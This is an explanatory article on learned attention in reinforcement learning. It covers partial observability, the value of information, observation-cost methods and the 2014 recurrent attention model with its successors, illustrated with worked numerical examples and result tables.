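# Learned attention in reinforcement learning: how agents come to look where they look, what they gain, and what their attention shows

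## What it means for an agent to allocate attention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward from its environment. An agent that plays a video game or steers a robot arm receives far more data at each moment than it needs for its next decision. Sometimes it cannot receive everything at once, because its camera points in one direction at a time. Since around 1990, researchers have built agents that learn which part of the available data to use, and since 2014 they have done so with deep neural networks. This learned selection is called attention. The word covers several mechanisms, which differ in what the agent gives up by attending to one thing rather than another.

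### Agents that do not see everything

At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and an observation, such as an image. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed; in modern systems the policy is a neural network. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that uses its policy to map an internal state to an action, then updates the state using that action and the new observation. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run. Many formulations multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even if the run never ends.

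The simplest theory assumes that each observation reveals the full state of the environment, meaning everything about it that affects what happens next. Chess comes close to meeting this assumption, but a robot in an office building does not. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses such a robot as its opening example. Corridors look like corners to it, and it may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. This kind of task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary decision process, plus an observation function that gives the probability of each observation after a given action has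 led to a given state.

An ideal agent in a POMDP keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for every state it might be in, and updates it after every step. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. The agent starts on one of the other three with equal probability. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. After one move east that does not reach the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has observed only that it is not at the goal, but it now has a good idea of where it is. A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that could help it act.

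In many such tasks it helps to divide actions into motor actions, which change the state, and sensory actions, which change only the observation. A robot gripping a block takes a motor action, and a robot turning its camera takes a sensory one. In *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (2023), Shang and Ryoo have the agent take one action of each type at every step, chosen by a motor policy and a sensory policy. This division is a convenience that the general theory does without. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, almost every action affects both the state and what the agent observes. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

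Learned control of perception predates deep learning. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, built a simulated agent that earned a reward for picking up a green block, which might lie under as many as three others. The agent had two markers, pointers it could attach to blocks. Its 20-bit input mostly covered the marked blocks and never fully described the pile. Eight of its fourteen commands were overt, such as grasping and placing, and the other six only moved the attention marker.

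An agent that attends to only part of its surroundings runs into what Whitehead and Ballard named perceptual aliasing, where two different situations produce the same input. In their example, positions on a line are numbered 0 to 7, with a reward of 5,000 at position 7 and a discount factor of 0.8. The true values of positions 2 and 5 are 2,048 and 4,000. If the two positions look identical, the learner stores one blended value for both. That value exceeds its estimate for position 4, so an agent at position 3 turns back to position 2. Standard learning algorithms drifted away from the best policy under these conditions, even when they started with it.

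To remedy this, Whitehead and Ballard had the agent take four perceptual actions after each overt one and act on the view with the highest estimated value. Whenever an estimate proved too high, the algorithm reset it to zero, since in a deterministic world a view whose value is repeatedly overestimated must be ambiguous. After 1,000 piles, the agent failed on fewer than 5% in a typical run, and on average it needed just under 12 steps, about a quarter more than the optimum. The method depended on the world being deterministic, and the agent had no memory. Whitehead and Ballard also described a circular problem that any learner of this type must overcome, which is that it has to look in the right places to learn the task but has to know the task to learn where to look.

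### Three things that share the name

An agent can choose what to sense by moving a camera or picking which patch of an image to receive, so the rest of the scene never reaches it. It can also weight what it has already sensed. In this case, the whole image enters the network, and an attention mechanism gives some regions more influence than others. Or it can weight what it remembers by computing which stored observations from earlier steps should influence its current action.

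Only choosing what to sense withholds information from the agent entirely. Weighting inside the network may come close when the action depends only on the weighted result, because a region with a weight of 0.001 then contributes almost nothing. But the network still received all the data and used it to compute the weights. This difference matters for interpretation. If the camera never pointed at a door, information visible only there cannot have shaped the action. If a soft weighting gave the door a weight near zero, the door may still have influenced the action through neighbouring regions, whose internal descriptions already include some information about their surroundings.

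The literature often blurs the line between weighting features and choosing where to look. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (Guo, Xu et al., 2021) describes attention as adaptive weighting of features by importance, but its category of spatial attention also includes networks that predict a single position to look at. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) is stricter, counting perception as active only when a system selects an action partly for the visual evidence it is expected to provide, and the resulting observation influences a later decision. A camera on a preset path does not qualify, although its view keeps changing, and neither does a model that reasons at length over one fixed image.

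### Hard and soft attention

Attention can be hard or soft, whatever the agent attends to. Hard attention selects some parts of the input and discards the rest. Soft attention takes a weighted average over all parts. Both usually begin with a score for each part. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose three locations, A, B and C, each hold a single number.

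| Location | Score | e^score | Weight | Number held | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.000 | | 7.10 |

Soft attention outputs 7.10. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities and draws one location, so it outputs 10 about two times in three, 0 about one time in four, and 5 otherwise. Its average over many draws is also 7.10.

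Soft and hard attention behave differently in training. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which computes the gradient, or how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Raising the score of A from 2 to 2.1 increases its weight to 0.687, and the soft output rises smoothly from 7.10 to 7.29. The hard mechanism can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number is below A's weight. If the number is 0.30, it picks A before and after the change, and the output stays at 10. If the number is 0.67, it picks B before and A after, and the output jumps from 0 to 10. The hard output is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps at a few points, so its gradient gives backpropagation no usable information about whether the score should have been higher.

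*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) built both soft and hard attention into a system that writes image captions one word at a time. A small network scored each location from its visual features and the words already produced, and these scores determined where the system attended next. Xu and colleagues trained the soft version with ordinary backpropagation and the hard version with a rule equivalent to REINFORCE, which makes a sampled choice more likely when the reward that follows is higher than expected. Such rules work, but they learn from noisy samples, and Xu and colleagues needed several extra techniques to stabilize training. Soft attention has a different drawback, which is that it must process every location before it can average them.

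In most later forms of soft attention, the score measures how well a query vector, which represents what the network currently needs, matches a key vector, which describes a location. The weights then average the content of the locations, called their values. In some agents, the query comes from the agent's internal state.

### What a look is worth

An agent that chooses its observations needs some basis for preferring one to another. One basis from decision theory is the value of information, which is how much an observation raises the reward the agent can expect from its later actions. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, on the left with probability 0.6, and the agent earns 1 for opening the correct door and 0 otherwise. Without looking, it should open the left door, which earns 0.6 on average. An observation that always reveals where the prize is raises the average to 1, so its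 value is 0.4.

Now suppose the look is correct only 80% of the time. If it indicates left, the probability that the prize is there rises to 0.86. If it indicates right, the probability of right is 0.73. In both cases the agent should follow it, and it wins 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8 of the time, so the look is worth 0.2. A look has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. A look at the colour of the carpet is therefore worth nothing, however sharp the image. A look at the doors that is right only 60% of the time is also worth nothing, because when it indicates right, the two doors become equally likely, and the agent does no better than if it had opened the left door from the start.

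Looking usually carries a penalty, if only in time. With a penalty of 0.1, the perfect look leaves a gain of 0.3 and the 80% look a gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.25, only the perfect look is worth taking. The value of a look also depends on what the agent has already learned. Suppose the agent can take at most two of the 80% looks. If the first indicates left, the second is worthless, because even a contradictory result only returns the probability of left to 0.6, and the agent opens that door anyway. If the first indicates right, a second look is worth about 0.07. With a penalty of 0.05 per look, the agent should therefore look again if the first result is right and stop if it is left, and no fixed schedule of looking can match that. The tiger problem, a standard exercise that Sutton and Barto include in their teaching slides, has the same structure. A tiger waits behind one of two doors,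 and for a small penalty the agent can listen and hear it on the correct side with probability 0.85.

An agent that learns from reward alone never has to calculate the value of information. Training favours policies that look in useful places because they earn more reward. A high score does not show that a trained agent's looks follow the value of information, so this has to be tested by experiment. Li and colleagues point out that, in general, task success alone cannot establish that active selection of observations helped. Establishing that requires comparing the agent with simpler ways of looking, such as random or fixed ones.

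### Agents that pay for each observation

In one line of research, the task itself penalizes observation. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) defines a decision process in which the agent incurs a penalty c each time it measures the state, and none when it relies on its own estimate. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, name materials design, medicine, and deep-sea and planetary robotics as areas where measurements are expensive.

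Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) found in *Act-Then-Measure* that AMRL-Q, an early algorithm for tasks that penalize the agent for measuring its state, always learns never to measure. AMRL-Q stores one value for acting with a measurement and one for acting without, and it updates both from the same reward and next state. It also subtracts the measurement penalty from the first value, which therefore always ends up lower. Neither value includes the benefit of measuring, which is a better choice one step later.

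In Krale and colleagues' alternative, the agent first picks the motor action as though all uncertainty will be gone at the next step, then decides whether measuring is worth its cost, c. In their example, the agent expects to land in one state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and each state rewards a different action. Acting without measuring earns 0.8 and measuring earns 1 − c, so the measurement is worth 0.2 − c. Krale and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy, this shortcut loses at most the discounted cost of measuring at every step. The loss can be that large because an agent that plans as though it will always know the state has no reason to choose a slightly worse route on which it wouldn't need to measure.

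In a three-state test where each measurement reduced the return by 0.05 and the best possible return was about 0.94, their full algorithm earned 0.93 and AMRL-Q earned 0.82. On a 16-square grid with holes to avoid, where each move had an even chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, a simpler version earned 0.75, compared with 0.41 for AMRL-Q and 0.40 for a method that relies on a general POMDP planner. These are averages over five runs in very small environments, and returns fell quickly as the grid grew. Each measurement also reveals the entire state, so the agent only has to learn when to look, not where.

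Sometimes looking changes the environment in a way that hurts the agent later, instead of incurring a direct penalty. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study an app that encourages physical activity. The agent decides when to send a prompt and when to survey users about their commitment, but too many surveys tire users and lower their later engagement. Because the survey is a sensory action that also changes the state, it can't be cleanly separated from motor actions. Gao and colleagues also explain that an agent may always need to look, because even if it knows exactly how its environment works, it can't predict chance events and has to check what happened.

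### Large observations, memory and Atari games

In the small grids above, a program can list every state in a table. Attention becomes interesting to engineers when the input is high-dimensional, meaning that it consists of very many numbers, and such a table is no longer possible. An Atari frame at the common research resolution of 84 by 84 has 7,056 pixels, and a thousand remembered frames have about seven million. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly with the number of objects. Twenty distinct blocks can be stacked in a single tower in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and the differences between nearly all of them are irrelevant to an agent that needs one green block.

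No agent can maintain an exact belief state over possibilities on that scale. Agents usually use a recurrent neural network instead. At each step, the network computes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the latest observation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists recurrent networks among the standard responses to partial observability, alongside explicit estimation of beliefs. One common type, the long short-term memory (LSTM), has learned gates that control what the network stores and erases. Training shapes the hidden state to help the agent earn reward, but does not guarantee that it retains everything a true belief state would.

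Much of the research on attention in deep reinforcement learning uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The games differ widely, each has a score that can serve as reward, and the agent plays from the screen image. The usual baseline is the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the expected return of every joystick action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. Atari also suits experiments on looking because researchers can hide any part of the screen. In one condition, Shang and Ryoo give their agent a window of 20 by 20 pixels, under 6% of the frame, and compare the agent with a DQN that receives the whole picture.

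Raw scores can't be compared across games, since a game of Pong ends at 21 points and scores in other games run into the tens of thousands. Researchers therefore report a human-normalised score, which is the agent's score minus that of random play, divided by a reference human's score minus that of random play. If random play earns 200 points, the human 7,200 and the agent 3,700, the agent has 3,500 of a possible 7,000, or 50%. A score of 100% means the agent matched the reference player, who need not be an expert. Many papers give the median over games because a few games with very high percentages can dominate an average. Some normalised scores use a different reference. Shang and Ryoo, for example, divide by the score of a DQN with the full view, so 1.0 in their Atari results means that an agent with a restricted view did as well as that DQN.

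## The recurrent attention model of 2014

Whitehead and Ballard's 1991 agent shifted its attention among a few blocks in a simulated pile. The recurrent attention model (RAM), which Mnih, Heess and colleagues presented in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), applies the same idea to images of thousands of pixels. It is a neural network that takes a series of small looks at an image, stores what it has found, and learns where to look from the reward that follows. This is hard attention applied to sensing. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, call RAM the first systematic deep-learning framework for viewing a fixed image this way, and note that it already had every component current systems use.

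### Earlier systems that learned where to look

*Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine* (Larochelle and Hinton, 2010) described an image classifier with an artificial retina. The retina copied exact pixel values near the point of fixation and averaged the rest over hexagons that grew with distance from that point. A view of this kind is called a glimpse. A controller scored every position on a grid, and training pushed each score towards the log-probability that the classifier would give the correct label after looking there. At test time the system always chose the highest-scoring position that it had not yet visited. This rule is greedy, meaning that the system chose each look only for its immediate benefit and did not consider whether it would make later looks more useful.

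Larochelle and Hinton also built a test in which they knew the best place to look. Each image of 15 by 15 pixels had a three-pixel bar near its edge, and the system had to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. One of eight symbols at the centre indicated where the bar was. The system looked first at the centre, only to choose its next position, and then had one look to find the answer. It solved all 48 possible images when training also pushed the network to model the appearance of its glimpses, but stayed at 50% error, which is chance, when training covered only the label. The symbol carries no information about the bar's orientation, so training on the label alone did not push the network to represent the symbol, and the controller could not use it to choose where to look.

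Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Infomax Control of Eye Movements*, treated eye movement as a POMDP. Their simulated searcher looked for a target on a grid, received noisy evidence that was strongest at the centre of its gaze, and kept an exact belief state. Its reward was higher the more concentrated its belief about the target's location. On a grid of 49 positions, the trained searcher reached 90% accuracy about 1.1 fixations sooner than a greedy rule that maximised the chance of being right after the next look, and about 3.5 fixations sooner than random looking. It tended to look beside likely positions, because it could still see them clearly enough to confirm a target while checking other positions at the same time.

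*Learning where to Attend with Deep Architectures for Image Tracking* (Denil, Bazzani and colleagues, 2011) also used certainty as the reward, in a system that followed an object through video. One pathway recognised the object, while another estimated its position, speed and scale and learned which fixations left the least uncertainty about its location. Rewards of this type need an explicit probability model of the agent's beliefs. RAM has no such model, and its reward depends only on whether the agent succeeds at the task.

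### One step of the model

RAM repeats a cycle for a fixed number of glimpses. Each cycle starts with a sensor, which has no learned parameters. For images of 60 by 60 pixels, the sensor cuts out three square patches centred on the current location, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger two to 12 by 12. The resulting 3 × 144 = 432 numbers represent the image in fine detail near the current location and more coarsely further out.

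The designers modelled this layout on the eye and fixed it by hand. Later work gives it some independent support. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (2016) describes a model that learns the layout of its own sensor. In Hassler and colleagues' summary, the model developed a sharp centre and a coarse surround without any instruction, provided it could only shift its gaze and not zoom.

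The glimpse network then combines the sensor's output with the location it came from. One layer turns the 432 numbers into 128 features, a second turns the two coordinates into another 128, and a third merges both sets into a vector g of 256 numbers. The coordinates matter because the same curved stroke can be the top of a 9 or the bottom of a 6.

The core network is recurrent. Its hidden state h, also 256 numbers, follows the rule h_t = max(0, A·h_(t−1) + B·g_t + c), where A and B are learned weight matrices, c is a learned vector, and the maximum sets negative entries to zero.

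Two small networks take the hidden state as input. The location network outputs the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point in the image, and the agent draws its next location from a normal distribution centered on that point with a fixed spread. The action network uses a softmax to choose among the ten digits, which it does only after the last glimpse in the classification experiments. The location network is thus the sensory policy, and the action network takes the place of a motor policy, although naming a digit does not change the image.

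The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give determine how many parameters each part has on the 60-by-60 images.

| Component | Input | Output | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse sensor | Image, location | 432 numbers | 0 |
| Glimpse network | 432 numbers, 2 coordinates | 256 numbers | 121,856 |
| Core network | Glimpse vector, previous state | 256 numbers | 131,584 |
| Location network | Hidden state | 2 coordinates | 514 |
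| Action network | Hidden state | 10 probabilities | 2,570 |
| Total | | | 256,524 |

Mnih and colleagues also suggest adding an action that lets the agent stop looking, and a negative reward for each glimpse. They report that in preliminary experiments the network learned to stop once it had enough information to classify confidently.

### How reward trains the location network

Cropping a patch at a sampled location is a hard choice, so backpropagation cannot train the location network, and Mnih and colleagues use REINFORCE instead. The agent runs M times with its current policy, and the learning rule estimates the gradient of the expected reward J as

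∇J ≈ (1/M) Σ_i Σ_t ∇ log π(u_t | s_1:t) · (R_t − b_t)

Here i indexes the runs and t the steps within a run. The agent's choice at step t is u_t, and s_1:t is everything it had observed and done up to then. π is the probability the policy gave to that choice, and R_t is the reward that followed. The baseline b_t is the reward the agent should have expected at that point. Another output learns to predict this baseline by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards received.

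For a normal distribution, the gradient of log π with respect to the mean is the sampled point minus the mean, divided by the variance. Suppose the location network proposes a horizontal coordinate of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent draws 0.30, and the baseline is 0.7. The gradient is then 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. If the agent names the right digit, the reward is 1 and the update is 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3, which moves the mean to the right, towards the place the agent looked. If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0 and the update is 10 × (0 − 0.7) = −7, which moves the mean away from that place. A small learning rate scales both steps down.

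The baseline makes individual updates vary less without changing their average. The probabilities of all possible draws sum to one, so the gradient of log π averages to zero over draws, and so does its product with any number that does not depend on the draw. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time wherever it looks, so that the correct average update is zero, and draws 0.10 or 0.30 with equal probability. The updates have a variance of 70 without the baseline and 21 with a baseline of 0.7.

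The signal is still crude. In the digit tasks, the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and every glimpse in the sequence is credited with the same reward. If the third of eight looks found the digit and the other seven were useless, the agent needs many samples to learn that. Mnih and colleagues first had the agent choose from a list of discrete locations, but found it difficult to learn policies over more than 25 of them. Eight looks at 25 locations allow about 150 billion sequences. With continuous coordinates, one update shifts a single mean, so success at one point also makes nearby points more likely to be chosen.

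When the training data include the correct answer, most of the network can learn without reward. Mnih and colleagues train with what they call a hybrid loss, in which the known label trains the action network by supervised learning and backpropagation carries the error back through the core and glimpse networks. Only the location network, which holds 514 of the roughly 257,000 parameters (0.2%), always learns from reward. The labels therefore shape the hidden state that the location network reads, an arrangement that failed in Larochelle and Hinton's test with the symbols. This is less of a problem with digits, because the ink that shows where a digit is also helps to identify it.

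Ranzato (2014), in *On Learning Where To Look*, trained a similar system by local search instead of reinforcement learning. For each training image, the system tried a small grid of positions around its predicted location, typically nine points two pixels apart, and moved the prediction towards the one with the lowest error. Ranzato trained the glimpses one after another, freezing the earlier ones, so an early glimpse could not learn to prepare for a later one. RAM allows this in principle because it trains the whole sequence together.

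### Digits in the centre, displaced, and among clutter

The experiments use MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. The comparison models receive the whole image. Some are fully connected, so every pixel has its own weight to every unit in the first layer. Others are convolutional and slide a small set of learned filters across the image before a fully connected layer combines the responses.

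On centred digits, each glimpse was a single patch of 8 by 8 pixels with no coarse surround, too small to hold a whole digit. RAM's error rate was 3.79% with two glimpses and 1.07% with seven, compared with 1.21% for the convolutional network and 1.69% for the fully connected one. The lead over the convolutional network is only 14 test images, which chance could easily produce, but the result does show that RAM can combine partial views. In the paper's earlier preprint, the error rate was 42.85% with a single randomly placed patch and 6.27% with two glimpses.

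For the next task, Mnih and colleagues placed each digit at a random position on a blank canvas of 60 by 60 pixels. RAM with eight glimpses had an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 1.62% for the convolutional network. They then cluttered the images with 8-by-8 fragments of other digits, using four fragments in the 60-by-60 images and eight in a larger set of 100 by 100 pixels. For the larger images, they added a fourth patch to the sensor, 96 pixels wide.

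The error rates on these cluttered images differ between the preprint and the published version, and both sets of numbers circulate.

| Image size and model | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60, convolutional network | 7.83% | 8.09% |
| 60 × 60, RAM, 4 glimpses | 7.1% | 4.96% |
| 60 × 60, RAM, 8 glimpses | 5.23% | 4.04% |
| 60 × 60, RAM, 8 random glimpses | not reported | 14.4% |
| 100 × 100, convolutional network | 16.51% | 14.35% |
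| 100 × 100, RAM, 4 glimpses | 14.95% | 9.41% |
| 100 × 100, RAM, 8 glimpses | 10.83% | 8.11% |
| 100 × 100, RAM, 8 random glimpses | not reported | 28.4% |

Later papers repeat the published numbers, and everything below relies on them. In the published version, RAM makes half as many errors as the convolutional network on the smaller images and 43% fewer on the larger ones. In the preprint, it made about a third fewer on both. RAM's own results improved most between the versions. Better training may account for part of the change, since a learning rate that falls steadily to zero appears only in the published text.

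The published version also added a control with random glimpses, which is the most informative row on learned looking. A RAM that looks at eight random places does much worse than the convolutional network. A RAM that learns where to look does much better than the random version, even with half as many glimpses. Any advantage RAM has therefore depends on the location network and cannot come from the sensor or the recurrent core alone.

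### What eight glimpses read and compute

Although RAM looks at small patches, it still processes many values. On the 60-by-60 images, eight glimpses deliver 8 × 432 = 3,456 values, nearly as many as the image's 3,600 pixels. With four glimpses, RAM processes 1,728 values, 48% of the pixel count, and still beats the convolutional network. On the larger images, each glimpse has four patches and 576 values, so eight glimpses deliver 4,608 values for an image of 10,000 pixels. The sharp central patches cover at most 1,152 of those pixels, under 12% of the image.

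The coarsest patch is 96 pixels wide, so it covers 92% of a 100-by-100 image when the agent looks at the centre. Each of its 144 values represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and a digit spans three or four blocks in each direction. That is too coarse to read most digits, but enough to show where there is ink. One look near the centre therefore gives the agent the rough locations of the candidates, and it only has to decide which of them to inspect.

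Mnih and colleagues present control over computation as a main attraction of RAM, because the computation per glimpse does not grow with the image, while a convolutional network's computation does. Based on the layer sizes, one glimpse on the 60-by-60 images takes about 253,000 multiplications, so eight take about 2.0 million. The convolutional network that RAM was compared with needs about 0.35 million. On the 100-by-100 images, RAM needs about 2.2 million and the convolutional network about 0.54 million. RAM thus used four to six times as many multiplications as the network it beat. If that network kept its design and RAM needed no extra glimpses or patches for bigger images, RAM would need fewer multiplications only above around 200 pixels a side, which is larger than any image in the 2014 experiments.

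### Where the lower error comes from

Mnih and colleagues suggest that RAM copes with clutter by not looking at it. Their results partly support this. Adding clutter to the 60-by-60 images multiplied the convolutional network's error by 5.0 and RAM's by 3.4. But if the agent could ignore the clutter entirely, its error would have stayed close to the 1.2% it achieved without it. Some of the clutter lands on or beside the digit, where the agent can't avoid it by choosing where to look, and the agent may sometimes settle on a piece of clutter instead of the digit.

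Moving the sensor also solves the problem of recognising a digit wherever it appears. Once the agent centres its sharp patch on the digit, the rest of the network receives much the same input whether the digit was at the top left or the bottom right. The filters in the convolutional network of 2014 responded in the same way everywhere, but the next layer had a separate weight for every position, so it had to learn what a 7 looks like at each place. To match the two models by number of parameters, Mnih and colleagues had to cut that layer from 256 units to 86 on the larger images, because there were so many positions to connect.

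Within about a year, better convolutional networks had overtaken RAM in accuracy. Almahairi, Ballas and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Capacity Networks*, trained two on the same 100-by-100 task. The last step in these networks keeps each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the image, so the position of that response no longer matters. The small network made 3.69% errors and the larger one 1.70%, against RAM's 8.11%. Judging by its layer sizes, the small network has about 41,000 weights, a sixth as many as the 2014 comparison network. It also used training techniques from 2014 and 2015 that Mnih and colleagues did not have. Both networks need more computation than RAM, with about 6.4 million multiplications for the small one and 84.5 million for the larger, compared with RAM's 2.2 million. RAM therefore offers less computation in exchange for lower accuracy, rather than a general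 advantage over convolutional networks.

Almahairi and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Their system runs a network that needs little computation over the whole image, measures which regions most affect the uncertainty of its answer, and runs a more computationally demanding network on only eight patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Its error rate was 1.39%, with 27.7 million multiplications. It selects its patches without reinforcement learning, and Almahairi and colleagues mention the computation needed to sample many sequences as a drawback of training RAM.

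The noise in that sampling probably also reduced RAM's accuracy. *DRAW* (2015) includes a soft version of RAM, in which a grid of overlapping filters extracts one 12-by-12 patch whose position and zoom can vary smoothly, so backpropagation can train the entire model. With eight glimpses, its error rate on the larger cluttered images was 3.36%, although it received one patch per glimpse and RAM received four. The soft version could also control its zoom and had an LSTM as its core, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule. Like other soft attention, it has to process the full image at every glimpse.

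### Catch

The last experiment is the only one in which the agent acts on a changing environment. In the game Catch, a one-pixel ball falls down a 24-by-24-pixel screen, bouncing off the sides, and the agent moves a two-pixel-wide paddle along the bottom. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the paddle is under the ball when it lands and 0 otherwise. At every step it moves its sensor and chooses whether the paddle goes left, goes right or stays. It has no labels to learn from, so all of its training comes from reward.

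The sensor has patches 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide, each resized to 6 by 6 pixels. One glimpse therefore gives the agent 108 values for a screen of 576 pixels. The agent knows the ball's exact position only when the ball is inside the central patch. After 20 million frames of training, the best agent from a random search over training settings caught the ball about 85% of the time. A paddle that never moved would catch about one ball in twelve if the balls landed evenly across the screen.

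Mnih and colleagues observed that the agent learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen, although it was not rewarded for tracking. This fits what the value of information would predict, since the ball's exact position matters most when it is about to land and the paddle has to be in the right column. Mnih and colleagues do not report results for an agent that sees the whole screen, or for one whose sensor stays still or moves at random. The widest patch spans the full screen, so an agent that kept its sensor at the centre might also play fairly well, and we cannot tell from the 85% how much the learned looking contributed. Later researchers used the same learning rule to train hard attention in agents for Atari games.

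### What the glimpse paths show

Mnih and colleagues drew the sequence of locations as a line across the image, and described the learned policy as avoiding empty and noisy areas and exploring around the digit. Unlike most pictures of what a network attends to, such a path records exactly which views the agent received and in what order. The preprint includes paths for images that the agent misclassified, which helps guard against choosing only flattering examples.

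The path does not show everything the agent saw, though. It marks only the centre of each look, while the wide patches take in most of the image at low resolution. A fragment far from the path may still have influenced the answer or the choice of where to look next. The centre of a look also need not be the thing of interest. Butko and Movellan's searcher, for example, learned to look beside the places it rated most likely to contain the target.

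The path also doesn't explain why the agent went where it did. An agent whose path ends on a digit could have recognised something digit-like from a distance, or it could have simply moved towards the most ink, since whole digits are larger than the 8 by 8 pixel clutter fragments. The 2016 study of a model with a learned sensor changed the clutter in its version of the task to prevent solutions that depend on the number of lit pixels in a region. Mnih and colleagues did not test for such a solution, so their paths fit both explanations.

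The random-glimpse control shows that the choice of location matters, but it is an easy baseline to beat because uniformly random glimpses often land in empty corners. A RAM that followed a fixed pattern would have been a stricter test. In one comparison on natural images, *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) reports 66.1% accuracy with random glimpses and 70.9% with a fixed pattern of centre and corners, so a simple routine can recover some of the gain without learning where to look.

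In Hassler and colleagues' experiments, which include cluttered digits, networks trained together with their own location policy outperformed networks trained on random locations, even when the second group received the learned paths at test time. The recognition part of the jointly trained networks had adapted to the views that their policy tended to supply. A glimpse path is therefore informative about one particular trained network and may be less useful to another.

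## Hard attention on photographs and other large images

The recurrent attention model needed more multiplications than the convolutional network it beat, because its images were small. Hard attention should therefore save most on larger images such as photographs, and researchers began to test this within months. It can reduce the number of arithmetic operations a network performs, which researchers count in billions (GFLOPs), or the number of pixels a camera delivers. Most of the systems below start with the complete image in memory, so they can only reduce operations.

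### Reading house numbers

Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, built the deep recurrent attention model (DRAM) to transcribe house numbers in Google Street View photographs. Three convolutional layers process each glimpse, and two stacked LSTM layers serve as the model's memory. The lower LSTM layer is used to identify the digits and the upper one to select the next location.

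DRAM also has a context network, which receives a small, coarse copy of the whole image and sets the starting state of the upper layer. The copy helps the model choose its first location, but it cannot directly affect how the model classifies digits, because information flows only from the lower layer to the upper one. Ba and colleagues chose this design because a network that can classify from the coarse copy may learn little from its glimpses. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits in noisy images of 100 by 100 pixels, with four glimpses per image. The error rate was 9% for the 2014 model, 7% for DRAM without the context network, and 5% for the full DRAM.

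The model reads house numbers from left to right, taking three glimpses per digit, until it outputs an end symbol. It takes at most 18 glimpses in total. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

| Image size | Model | Error | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 54 | Convolutional network, 10 layers | 4.11% | 2.1 |
| 54 × 54 | DRAM, one path | 5.1% | at most 0.2 |
| 54 × 54 | DRAM, average over several paths | 4.4% | 0.35 |
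| 54 × 54 | Two DRAMs, average over several paths | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 110 × 110 | Convolutional network, retrained | 5.60% | 8.5 |
| 110 × 110 | DRAM, fine-tuned | 5.1% | at most 1.1 |
| 110 × 110 | Two DRAMs, fine-tuned | 4.46% | at most 2.2 |

On the tightly cropped images, a single DRAM path takes a tenth of the ten-layer network's computation and makes about a quarter more errors. To match the best convolutional network of the time (3.96% error), Ba and colleagues had to average several paths from two models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. This took a third of the ten-layer network's operations.

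The larger images contain the same digits with more of the surrounding house front. The convolutional network's computation quadrupled, while a single DRAM path took no more than before, and DRAM now also had the lower error rate. The argument for selective looking predicts this pattern, though the images are still small, at 110 pixels a side.

### Why the location policy is hard to train

ImageNet, the standard test for classifying photographs, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Researchers were slow to get hard attention working on it. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) attributes much of the difficulty to sparse reward. The location policy earns a reward only when the final label is right, and an untrained classifier is right about once in 1,000 tries. At first, nearly every sequence of locations earns zero, so the policy cannot learn which locations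 are good.

The number of possible paths makes this worse. Their model, Saccader, chooses among 361 positions, so six glimpses without repeats allow about 2 × 10^15 paths. Each training update samples two of these paths per image.

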